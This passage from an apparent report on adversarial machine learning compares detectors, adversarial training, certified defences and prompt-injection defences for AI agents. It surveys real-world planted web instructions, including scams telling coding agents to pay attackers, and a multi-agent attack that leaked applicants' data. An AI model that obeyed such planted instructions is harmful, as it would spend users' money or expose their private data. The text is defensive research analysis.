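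Checks that compare frames over time are particularly weak for road signs, because a sticker on a sign appears in every frame and the frames therefore agree. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* predicts that such checks would do little against its attack for this reason.

Detectors of injected instructions in text have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three commercial or public detectors when the attacker could see the detector's score. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless text.

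Some altered inputs have detectable features, but a detector can rely on a feature only if the attack depends on it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past many patch defences but barely affected one that looks for general properties of patches. A patch without those properties is less effective. Similarly, a malware detector can rely on encryption code to identify ransomware because ransomware needs that code to work.

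### A hundred altered inputs among ten million

Even a very accurate detector can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 10 million inputs and attackers have altered 100 of them. The detector catches 99% of altered inputs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.99}{100 \times 0.99 + 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%$$

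For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one clean input in 100,000.

No detector in the table has been shown to be this good. At the 1% setting, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector would raise about 22 true alarms and 100,000 false ones. The detector with the perfect score was tested on only 1,780 clean samples. A detector that wrongly flags 0.17% of clean inputs would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on that many samples, but it would raise about 17,000 on 10 million inputs.

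A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 10 million frames in about 139 hours of driving, so 10,000 false alarms would be about 72 an hour. The alarms would probably come in clusters because successive frames are similar, but a car that braked at each cluster would still be dangerous. A mail program that moved suspicious messages to a separate folder could tolerate many more mistakes.

One remedy is to run a second, more resource-intensive check on only the flagged inputs. If it were as accurate as the first detector and made independent errors, it would leave 98 true alarms and 10 false ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a strange but harmless input may well set off both checks, and an adaptive attacker will design attacks to evade both.

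The same detector is more useful during a large campaign than against a lone vandal with one sticker. If attackers had altered 100,000 of the inputs, it would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

Inside attacks can be just as rare, but there are fewer events to check. If company A's staff log in to the training data 200 times a week, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of log-ins raises a false alarm about once every five weeks, and somebody can investigate each one. Outside inputs are harder to monitor partly because there are so many of them, which supports Herpig's conclusion for a reason he doesn't give.

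### Before the attack and afterwards

Herpig limits his general claim that outside attacks are harder to detect when he writes that they are much more difficult to detect "a priori", meaning beforehand. He also warns that an attack on the training data or the classifier will be very difficult to discover later if nobody notices it at the time. An attacker inside the training environment can carry out such an attack, so his general claim can't hold for detection at every point in time.

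The table compares two pairs of attacks on company A's stop-sign recogniser. In each pair, one attacker works outside and the other breaks in.

| Attack | Before it does harm | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign (outside) | No trace on company A's systems | The sticker stays until someone removes it |
| Hijacked camera (inside) | The break-in may set off an alarm | The camera's software or logs may show the change |
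| Photographs altered at the vendor (outside) | Company A can inspect them but may have no originals to compare | The flaw is hidden in the model |
| Photographs altered on company A's server (inside) | Access records may reveal the intruder | The flaw is hidden in the model, but an older backup would show which files changed |

In both pairs, the outside attack is harder to detect beforehand. Afterwards, detection depends more on whether the attacker changed a live input or the training data. The sticker may be the easiest of the four attacks to find after an accident, but a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears, regardless of who planted it or where.

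This advantage depends on somebody keeping the evidence. If the car doesn't save its camera images and the vandal has taken the sticker home, investigators will find only a crashed car and an ordinary sign. An infrared display also leaves nothing at the scene once it is removed.

For the training environment, Herpig recommends regularly reviewing logs that an intruder can't alter, so that the defender at least discovers an attack eventually and can retrain the model. But Company A can't review a vendor's logs if the vendor doesn't share them. Changes made to the photographs at the vendor are therefore hard to detect both before and after they cause harm, and they fit Herpig's general claim better than his own stop sign example does.

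### An attack or an ordinary mistake

A detector may correctly flag an input as unusual, but that doesn't show that anyone attacked the system. Xie and colleagues tested a second detector, which compares the drone's tracking with the person's position and posture. It raised an alarm for 66.3% of harmless umbrellas but only 52.4% of umbrellas with the pattern designed to evade it, so an operator who investigated every alarm would mostly find harmless umbrellas.

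Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Herpig points out that it may be difficult to tell whether an output is wrong because of flawed training data or because an attacker steered it. If a model misses a single stop sign, the cause could be a sticker, snow, low sun or a weakness that nobody has exploited.

Several failures together are more informative than one. Suppose the recogniser normally misses one stop sign in 1,000, and 12 of the 40 cars that pass a particular sign one afternoon miss it. The expected number of misses is 0.04, so something is almost certainly wrong at that junction. Company A could discover this without detecting anything odd in any individual image, if the cars report back and a map shows where the sign should be. But a branch in front of the sign would produce the same numbers, so someone would have to inspect the sign to find the cause.

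The pattern of errors in training data can be a clue that someone attacked it. A tired worker might mislabel 2,000 stop signs, but is unlikely to mislabel only the ones with a yellow square on them. To notice this pattern, though, an investigator has to think to check for yellow squares.

Intent is often clearer in text. There are few innocent reasons for an advertisement to contain an instruction to hide somebody else's email, so once company D finds that message, it hardly needs statistics to decide whether it was an attack.

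When a car can't read a sign, it should slow down whether the cause is snow or an attacker's sticker. The cause matters more later, because snow melts but an attacker who learns that one pattern has stopped working can try another.

### Proving who did it

Finding an altered object doesn't identify the person who altered it. Herpig gives the example of patches on a street that misdirect passing autonomous vehicles. It might be impossible to prove who put them there, because the street has no log-in records and hundreds of people may have walked along it.

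Investigators first have to establish which stage the attacker tampered with. If company A's cars start missing stop signs that have yellow squares on them, the culprit could be someone at the photograph vendor, an employee, or whoever uploaded the pre-trained model that company A started from. That model may have passed through several people who each altered it. Herpig considers subtle changes to such models difficult to detect and even harder to attribute. The person who put the square on the sign may also be different from the person who tampered with the data or model.

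Attacks inside a controlled environment usually leave better records, but these can also implicate the wrong person. If an outsider stole an employee's password and used it to change the labels, the log would list the change under her account.

Some outside attackers are easy to identify because the attack requires them to be physically present. An attacker who uses a patterned umbrella to fool a drone has to stand in front of its camera while it films them. Someone who buys an expired domain to poison a dataset can do so remotely, but has to pay a registrar, which may have a name and card number, though these may not be genuine.

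Company A can replace a sign or retrain a model without knowing who was responsible for the attack. But the police can't charge anyone until they identify the vandal, who can meanwhile put stickers on more signs.

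## Defending a system whose inputs come from outside

A defence can work without detecting the attack. If company A's recogniser still reads a stop sign with stickers on it, the car stops, whether or not anything flags the stickers. A stranger's email that deceives company D's assistant does little harm if the assistant can't do anything serious. Herpig's claim that outside attacks are also harder to defend against therefore needs its own argument.

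### Why the attacker has the advantage

The argument has four premises, each of them partly true.

Defenders can't secure the sources of their inputs. Company A can't guard every road sign, and company D can't stop strangers from writing emails. But defenders can often choose which sources to rely on. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a full-access inspection of machine learning systems with millions of users, recommends inputs that are hard to fake. Anyone who can edit an image file can easily replace the whole picture. A physical object takes skill to make, and one that deceives a depth sensor is even harder to make and easier to notice.

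Nobody can list every possible change to an input. A web form can reject a forbidden character, but it is hard to define an invalid picture. Evtimov and colleagues think a car should ignore a stop sign printed on a poster, yet the usual training sets don't label printed signs separately from real ones. But a defender may not need the list, because some proofs cover a whole class of changes at once. Company D can't list every possible email either, but its assistant has only a few tools, so the company can list everything the assistant is able to do.

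Engineers can't patch a learned fault like a line of code, because no single parameter contains it and retraining may make correct answers wrong. Evtimov and colleagues also found that other software often depended on how a model's outputs were distributed. Some operators had to run the old model beside the new one until they had collected enough new outputs, so models with known weaknesses stayed in use for a long time. Herpig adds that some models have no direct update channel. Evtimov and colleagues had more success leaving the model alone and surrounding it with separate checks, which engineers can change quickly. Cylance partly followed this approach when it added checks for tampering, although an attacker can study those checks too.

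Defenders have to release a system before attackers respond to it. After a company sells a car, for example, an attacker can buy one and look for weaknesses. But a live attack usually takes several tries. Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model's parameters. A service can make such attacks harder by cutting off users after several suspicious inputs. That defense wouldn't have stopped Skylight's researchers, because they tested Cylance's product on their own computers.

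The lack of control over the source is the only difficulty unique to outside attacks. An intruder on company A's server also has countless changes to choose from, can leave a fault that is hard to patch, and acts after the defences are in place. But company A may be able to keep the intruder off the server, which would prevent these other difficulties. It doesn't control the road signs its system reads, so it has to deal with them there.

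### Training a model on attacks

*Adversarial training* puts the missing opponent into the training formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker. For each photograph $x_i$, it is the largest error that any change $\delta_i$ can cause if no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the altered photographs. *AdaGAT* (2025) describes this as min-max optimisation. In practice, the computer alternates between the two:

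1. It takes a batch of photographs and the current parameters.
2. It moves the pixels in several small steps that raise the error, and pulls back any value that goes past the limit.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower the error on the altered photographs.
4. It starts again with a new batch, and has to design new attacks because the parameters have changed.

With ten attack steps per batch, this takes about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. The search in step 2 doesn't always find the worst change, so the finished model isn't guaranteed to withstand it.

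The public leaderboard RobustBench compares models designed to resist adversarial inputs on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its standard set of attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

| Model | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
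| Highest-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress, but it has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model first. That model used 300 million extra synthetic images, yet it gets more than a quarter of the photographs wrong under attack. The second-place model scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. Four other published defences on the leaderboard score below 2%.

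The table also understates the loss of accuracy from hardening, because the best model is a much larger network than the ordinary one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on clean pictures was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the attack limit above, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a weaker attack limit on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 3.5 points. About half of these comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the averages ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less.

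The stop-sign recogniser with two invented features suggests that a model becomes safer but slightly less accurate when it stops using the faint pixel pattern and relies on the octagonal outline.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On ImageNet, the hardened models lose 8.5 points on clean pictures and get 46.7% of attacked ones right. If an ordinary model gets no attacked pictures right, the two make equally many mistakes when the share of attacked inputs is

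$$q = \frac{8.5}{8.5 + 46.7} \approx 15\%$$

Few systems face attacks that often. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, a mistake caused by an attacker would have to be about 18,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the hardened model. That could be true for a door lock with face recognition, but it is very unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

### A guarantee for small changes

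Tests can only show that known attacks fail, whereas a *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the system's answer.

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a proof for any image classifier. The software makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. It runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives the winning label to at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. Then no change smaller than the radius

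$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies to the left. The size of a change is its straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5 and the share is at least 0.99, the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

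The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and at most 1% of the cloud gets a wrong label. That 1% is easiest to exploit if it all lies beyond a flat boundary on one side of the cloud, 2.33 standard deviations (a distance of 1.16) from the centre. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud. For a wrong label to become the most common, the attacker has to push half the cloud past the boundary, which means moving the centre by 1.16.

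The software can't try every possible copy, so it estimates the share from a sample. If 690 runs of the classifier all return "stop sign", the share is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, since 0.99⁶⁹⁰ is just under 0.001. At 20 camera frames a second, this takes 13,800 runs a second.

A radius of 1.16 is also small. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and the guarantee covers an attacker who changes every number by about 0.02, or one number from 0 to 1. It does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three numbers by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Adding a white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels to a black background is a distance of about 17.

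More noise doesn't necessarily help. Doubling it to 1.0 would double the radius if 99% of the copies still got the same label. But noise hides detail, and if that share fell to 85%, the radius would shrink to 1.04.

The certificate covers one picture at a time and guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, that wrong answer can have a certificate too. The certificate doesn't cover poisoned training data, a false lidar reading or a sign that somebody has taken down.

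Training a network for provable robustness can also reduce its accuracy. RobustBench includes a 2020 network trained for a different kind of proof, which covers changes of up to 8 steps in every pixel value. The network got 32.64% of pictures right under attack, and the proof guaranteed 32.24%, so a better attack could lower the result by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the network got only 44.73% of ordinary pictures right.

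### Attackers who don't need tiny changes

Evtimov and colleagues object that most real attackers can't make tiny changes to the numbers a model receives, and aren't limited to tiny changes anyway. They cite a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which found no realistic scenario where the change had to be invisible, and many where simpler attacks were available. For example, a vandal who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping can put a bag over the stop sign. In 2019, another team used a projector to show false signs, pedestrians and lane markings to a car with driver assistance. If the objection is right, a model could rank first on RobustBench without making any product safer.

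Two attacks that worked on real products did not rely on small changes to the input. Skylight added a large block of text to its malware, and KataGo's opponents built huge rings of stones.

Small changes are still worth studying because everyone agrees on the right answer. A stop sign with imperceptible noise is still a stop sign, whereas people may disagree about one that is half covered. A model that fails on small changes is unlikely to cope with harder ones, but a high score on small changes is only weak evidence that it can handle stickers. The methods are more useful than the scores because adversarial training can search for the worst sticker instead of the worst noise, provided a computer can simulate stickers realistically.

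Certificates can also cover patches of any colour or pattern. One approach is to divide the picture into narrow, overlapping vertical strips, classify each strip separately and choose the label with the most votes. For example, a picture 32 pixels wide gives 32 votes if a 4-pixel-wide strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the right edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, it moves all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 16. If "stop sign" wins by 25 votes to 7, its lead is 18, so no patch of that width can change the answer.

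This protects against a printed pattern that would be far outside the smoothing radius, but the protection depends on the size and number of patches. Two separate patches of the same width could touch 16 strips and overturn a lead of 32, so even a unanimous vote would carry no guarantee. Eykholt's team put several stickers on each sign. A strip 4 pixels wide also shows very little of an object, so the classifier has to rely on small local clues. The vote doesn't help if the patch covers the whole sign.

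### Defences for language models against adaptive attacks

Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, so the evidence for most defences against prompt injection comes from tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* repeated such tests on 12 defences with attackers who adapted to each one, and the attackers broke all 12. These included some defences against users who try to get harmful answers.

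Some defences change only the prompt. One marks which text came from the user and which came from outside, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model on known attacks did no better. Against one model trained this way, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

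The MELON defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless hidden one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text must have caused it. The defence relies on keeping this check secret. Adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time when attackers didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when they did.

People did better than the automated attacks on a selected set of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants together succeeded in all of them.

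These attackers had a lot of computing power and often got much more feedback than a stranger would, so the 95% figure, like the results of Anthropic's stress test, doesn't measure the risk from an ordinary malicious email.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary attacker. A language model wrote the attacks and had six rounds to improve them, with only the number of successful attacks as feedback. The table gives results for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

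| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that look like injected instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites outside text without the injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions and checks departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

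The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so all four defences helped. But PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also deleted text that the agents needed. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model, PIGuard lowered that share from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

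Attacks also succeeded more often when the user let the outside text determine what the agent should do, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker can then write something that looks like another item on the list. Against PIGuard, attacks on such tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the whole task. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with the other two filters.

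Training can do better than these filters. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models to have the same internal activity just before answering, whether or not the input contained an injected instruction. This cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-OSS-20B from nearly 100% to 37.0%. A method that trained the model's answers instead did better against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 57.4% of the time, so a developer who tested only fixed attacks would have picked the weaker defence. Neither method held up on Gemma-4-E4B-it, and the tests didn't involve agents with tools.

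The most encouraging result comes from a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules about what it must never do in response to an email. All 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.05%.

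But most of those emails presumably came from amateurs, and the task was narrow. Attacks on the same model succeeded far more often when it operated a computer without safeguards. Willison thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Separating instructions from data

Any of these defences may fail, so what a deceived system can do next matters. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) concluded that adaptive attackers might get past any single published defence, and that defenders should therefore combine measures at several levels.

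CaMeL, a design from 2025, gives an agent something like the separation of commands from data that protects databases from SQL injection. If company D used it, a request to summarise urgent messages would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program, which fetches the new messages, summarises the urgent ones and displays the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The privileged model never receives the text of the messages.
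3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks it against company D's rules before every tool call.

The stranger's email can't make this assistant mark the deadline email as read, however persuasive its wording, because the program contains no such step. But the quarantined model still reads the stranger's instruction and may leave the deadline out of the summary, and CaMeL doesn't prevent that kind of misleading answer.

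An attacker can also influence which of its existing options the program chooses. If the program texts the employee about urgent messages and files the rest, a stranger who gets a message classified as urgent can make the program text her.

The separation can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The researchers placed an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the instruction as data but included it in a request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as if it came from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

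One proposed defence is to pass data between agents through a separate channel. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channel. The 0% result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tests used fixed attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The design itself is better evidence, because it keeps outside text away from the model that plans the actions.

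Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces agents' performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes agents with CaMeL as performing about as well on ordinary tasks as undefended ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of multi-step professional tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered the share by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced performance the most on four of five models. They cite a test on more open-ended tasks in which agents with CaMeL completed none.

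Much of the loss follows from the design. The privileged model isn't allowed to read the messages and has to write its program before anyone knows what they contain, so it can't handle a request like "do whatever my manager's latest email asks". Stronger models write better programs, which may explain why they lose less, but they have the same limitation.

### Narrow permissions

A simpler measure is to give the agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. Progent, another defence that Ma and colleagues tested, derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request, and a separate program blocks everything else. Adaptive attacks against Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

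Permissions work best when someone can tell in advance what a task involves. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on the first benchmark. On a second one, which covered shopping, coding and everyday errands, both tested models completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

An attacker can still misuse a permitted action. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a bill, the assistant needs permission to make a payment. A forged bill can then supply the attacker's account number without containing anything that looks like an instruction. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard let such a bill through and the agent paid the attacker.

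A defence called ROPE addresses this by blocking a payment if the account number came from outside text rather than from the user. It lowered the score by at most 7 points on the first benchmark and did better than the other system-level defences on the second, though some of ROPE's designers also designed that benchmark. Applied strictly, the rule would also block payment of a legitimate bill from a new supplier until the employee confirmed the account.

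### Independent sensors

For physical systems, Evtimov and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of input, so that an attacker has to manipulate all of them. They give no measurements and call for research on the resources this would require of the attacker and the defender.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on what the car does when the two disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving the camera and an independent 10% chance of deceiving the lidar. If the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle, the attacker must deceive both to hide a real obstacle, which works 1% of the time. But deceiving either one is enough to create a false obstacle, which works 19% of the time. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, the figures swap. A designer who fears collisions more than needless braking will choose the first rule and accept that attackers can stop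 the car more easily.

The calculation also assumes independence, which an attacker can break by making the lidar detect a false car in front of a real one. Lidar adds little for road signs, so a map of known signs is a more useful second source, although it will be wrong about newly installed signs.

### Human approval

Herpig suggests that a person should always have to approve certain decisions by the system before they take effect. This suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting records or forwarding private messages to a stranger. It does not stop an attack that also deceives the person.

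Approval becomes less reliable if the system asks for it too often. Suppose an employee approves 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. She will see a malicious one about every 200 working days, and by then she may be clicking "approve" without reading. A safer system asks rarely and takes the details it displays from a source the attacker can't change. If company D's assistant wants to pay a bill, the screen should show the account number from the payment itself next to the one the company used last time, not the assistant's description of the payment.

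A car approaching a junction has no time to ask anyone, but Company A can limit the damage by making the car slow down wherever the map shows a stop sign that the camera doesn't find. The car will sometimes slow down for a sign that the council has removed, which is a nuisance but much safer than failing to slow down for one that is still there.

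## Which outside attacks occur in practice

Company A can't afford every defence, so it needs to know which attacks people carry out in practice. Laboratory success rates don't show this, because an attack can work and still not be worth the effort.

### Cost and reach

An attack's *cost* is everything the attacker has to put into it, including money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Its *reach* is the number of systems that one piece of work can affect. Suppose an attack costs $C$ and reaches $N$ systems. If it succeeds against each one with probability $p$, and each success is worth $v$ to the attacker, the expected profit is

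$$N p v - C$$

*SpacePhish* (2022) points out that real attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect a positive return. A defence can therefore be useful without stopping every attack, as long as it raises attackers' costs enough to deter them.

Herpig suggests that cheaper attacks may happen in the outside world, while an attacker with enough resources would probably target the training environment, where one success can put a lasting flaw in every copy of the model. This makes sense for the stop-sign recogniser. A sticker costs almost nothing, but it reaches few cars and seldom fools a production model. Breaking into company A costs much more but could affect every car that runs the model.

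An attack can affect many systems if they take in the same material or share the same weakness, and the attacker doesn't always have to break in. Attackers could cheaply add material to public datasets by buying expired domains, and every customer's copy of Cylance's product shared the bias that Skylight found.

Web text is the hardest case for Herpig's suggestion, because a page costs very little to publish and any number of agents may read it.

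### Instructions planted on web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for about 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two indexes of internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

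Just 54 templates made up 95% of the total, and the most common one was an instruction for the model to drop its task and return random numbers.

Few of the instructions came from outsiders tampering with someone else's site. Site operators had placed 78.4% of them on their own sites. Another 20.1% were in material others had published through a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions. The table shows what the instructions seemed to be for. Its rows overlap because some instructions had more than one purpose. A host is roughly one website.

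| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the protection of material as defensive, but many sites do both. With only 2,042 hosts in all, at least 1,617 must appear in both of the top two rows. A site owner who tries to make a crawler return random numbers may only want to keep it off the site. The 13 attempts to extract secrets are much closer to what people usually mean by an attack, and they make up less than 0.1% of the total.

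Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a passage was hidden from human readers. Closed commercial models followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction but still followed it.

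These tests covered only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with access to email or money would follow such instructions. The rates were also low partly because the instructions were crude. Participants in Gray Swan's competition, who could tailor their attacks, had more success, even against models much stronger than some of those tested here.

The search probably missed the more skilful attacks. It could find only text that resembled known examples, and an attacker who has read the research can avoid the usual phrases. It also missed instructions inside images, most instructions in languages other than English, and pages that show one text to a crawler and another to an AI agent. The figure of one page in 124,000 is therefore a lower bound for planted instructions of all kinds. It also doesn't measure how many agents read them, since a page in the crawl may have no visitors.

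Google reported a similar search in April 2026 and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, all less sophisticated than the methods security researchers had already published. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase may not represent many pages.

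### Campaigns that tried to make agents pay

Some attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, and put instructions in parts of the pages that people don't see.

One page imitated the documentation for programming software. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the payment to a cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as genuine and rank it first.

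Zscaler tested its own agent on the pages with 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them. Two other models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. The campaigns were real, but these successes occurred in Zscaler's tests, and Mascellino reports no payment by a victim's agent.

A scam like this could be profitable even if it rarely works. If the page cost a hypothetical $50 to set up and promote, the attacker would need 17 payments of $3 to make a profit. That would take about 110 visits if agents paid as often as the models in Zscaler's test, or 1,700 if only one agent in 100 paid. The attacker's main problem may be attracting enough agents that can make payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such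 attacks, which could lower the cost.

Known losses from outside attacks are still rare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 89 were demonstrations of attacks, mostly on products already in use, and 76 of the demonstrations used prompt injection. Another 72 incidents happened in the wild, but 62 of them had no attacker and only two were prompt injection.

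Most of the harm in practice came from the agents' own decisions in ordinary situations, such as handling a long inbox or an amount given in the wrong unit. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same periods, incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, or from about four a month to six. If these figures are representative, a company that deploys an agent should worry at least as much about the agent's mistakes as about instructions from outsiders. Limiting the agent's permissions helps with both problems.

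### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Attackers have evaded spam filters for decades, usually by simple means such as padding their messages with extra words.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is typical, and that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine learning systems. In the slides for the paper, Apruzzese (2023) reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

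The team then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate a bank or another trusted business to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Disguising a phishing page often moves its score towards the harmless side, so these samples are a sensible place to look for evasion. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* describes a related study in which two of the same researchers identified 11 evasion tactics used on real phishing sites. For example, a phisher can blur or crop a bank's logo without knowing anything about the detector's parameters.

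But looking at uncertain cases misses the attacks that work very well, because they make the model confidently wrong, as Skylight's did with Cylance's product. A phishing page that fooled the detector this completely wouldn't be among the 9,000. The evidence shows that simple evasion is common, but it is weaker on whether anybody uses more advanced methods.

Attackers also have practical reasons to use simple methods. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), an attacker who wants to evade a network intrusion detector normally can't see the model's gradients or query it. Changing the traffic blindly requires neither gradients nor queries. In the profit formula, computing gradients raises $C$, so it makes sense only if it also raises $p$ enough to compensate.

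In the best-known military example, satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. A NATO official initially thought the tyres were there to protect the planes from drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them differently, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. This explains why the tyres might work, but it isn't evidence that they ever caused a missile to miss.

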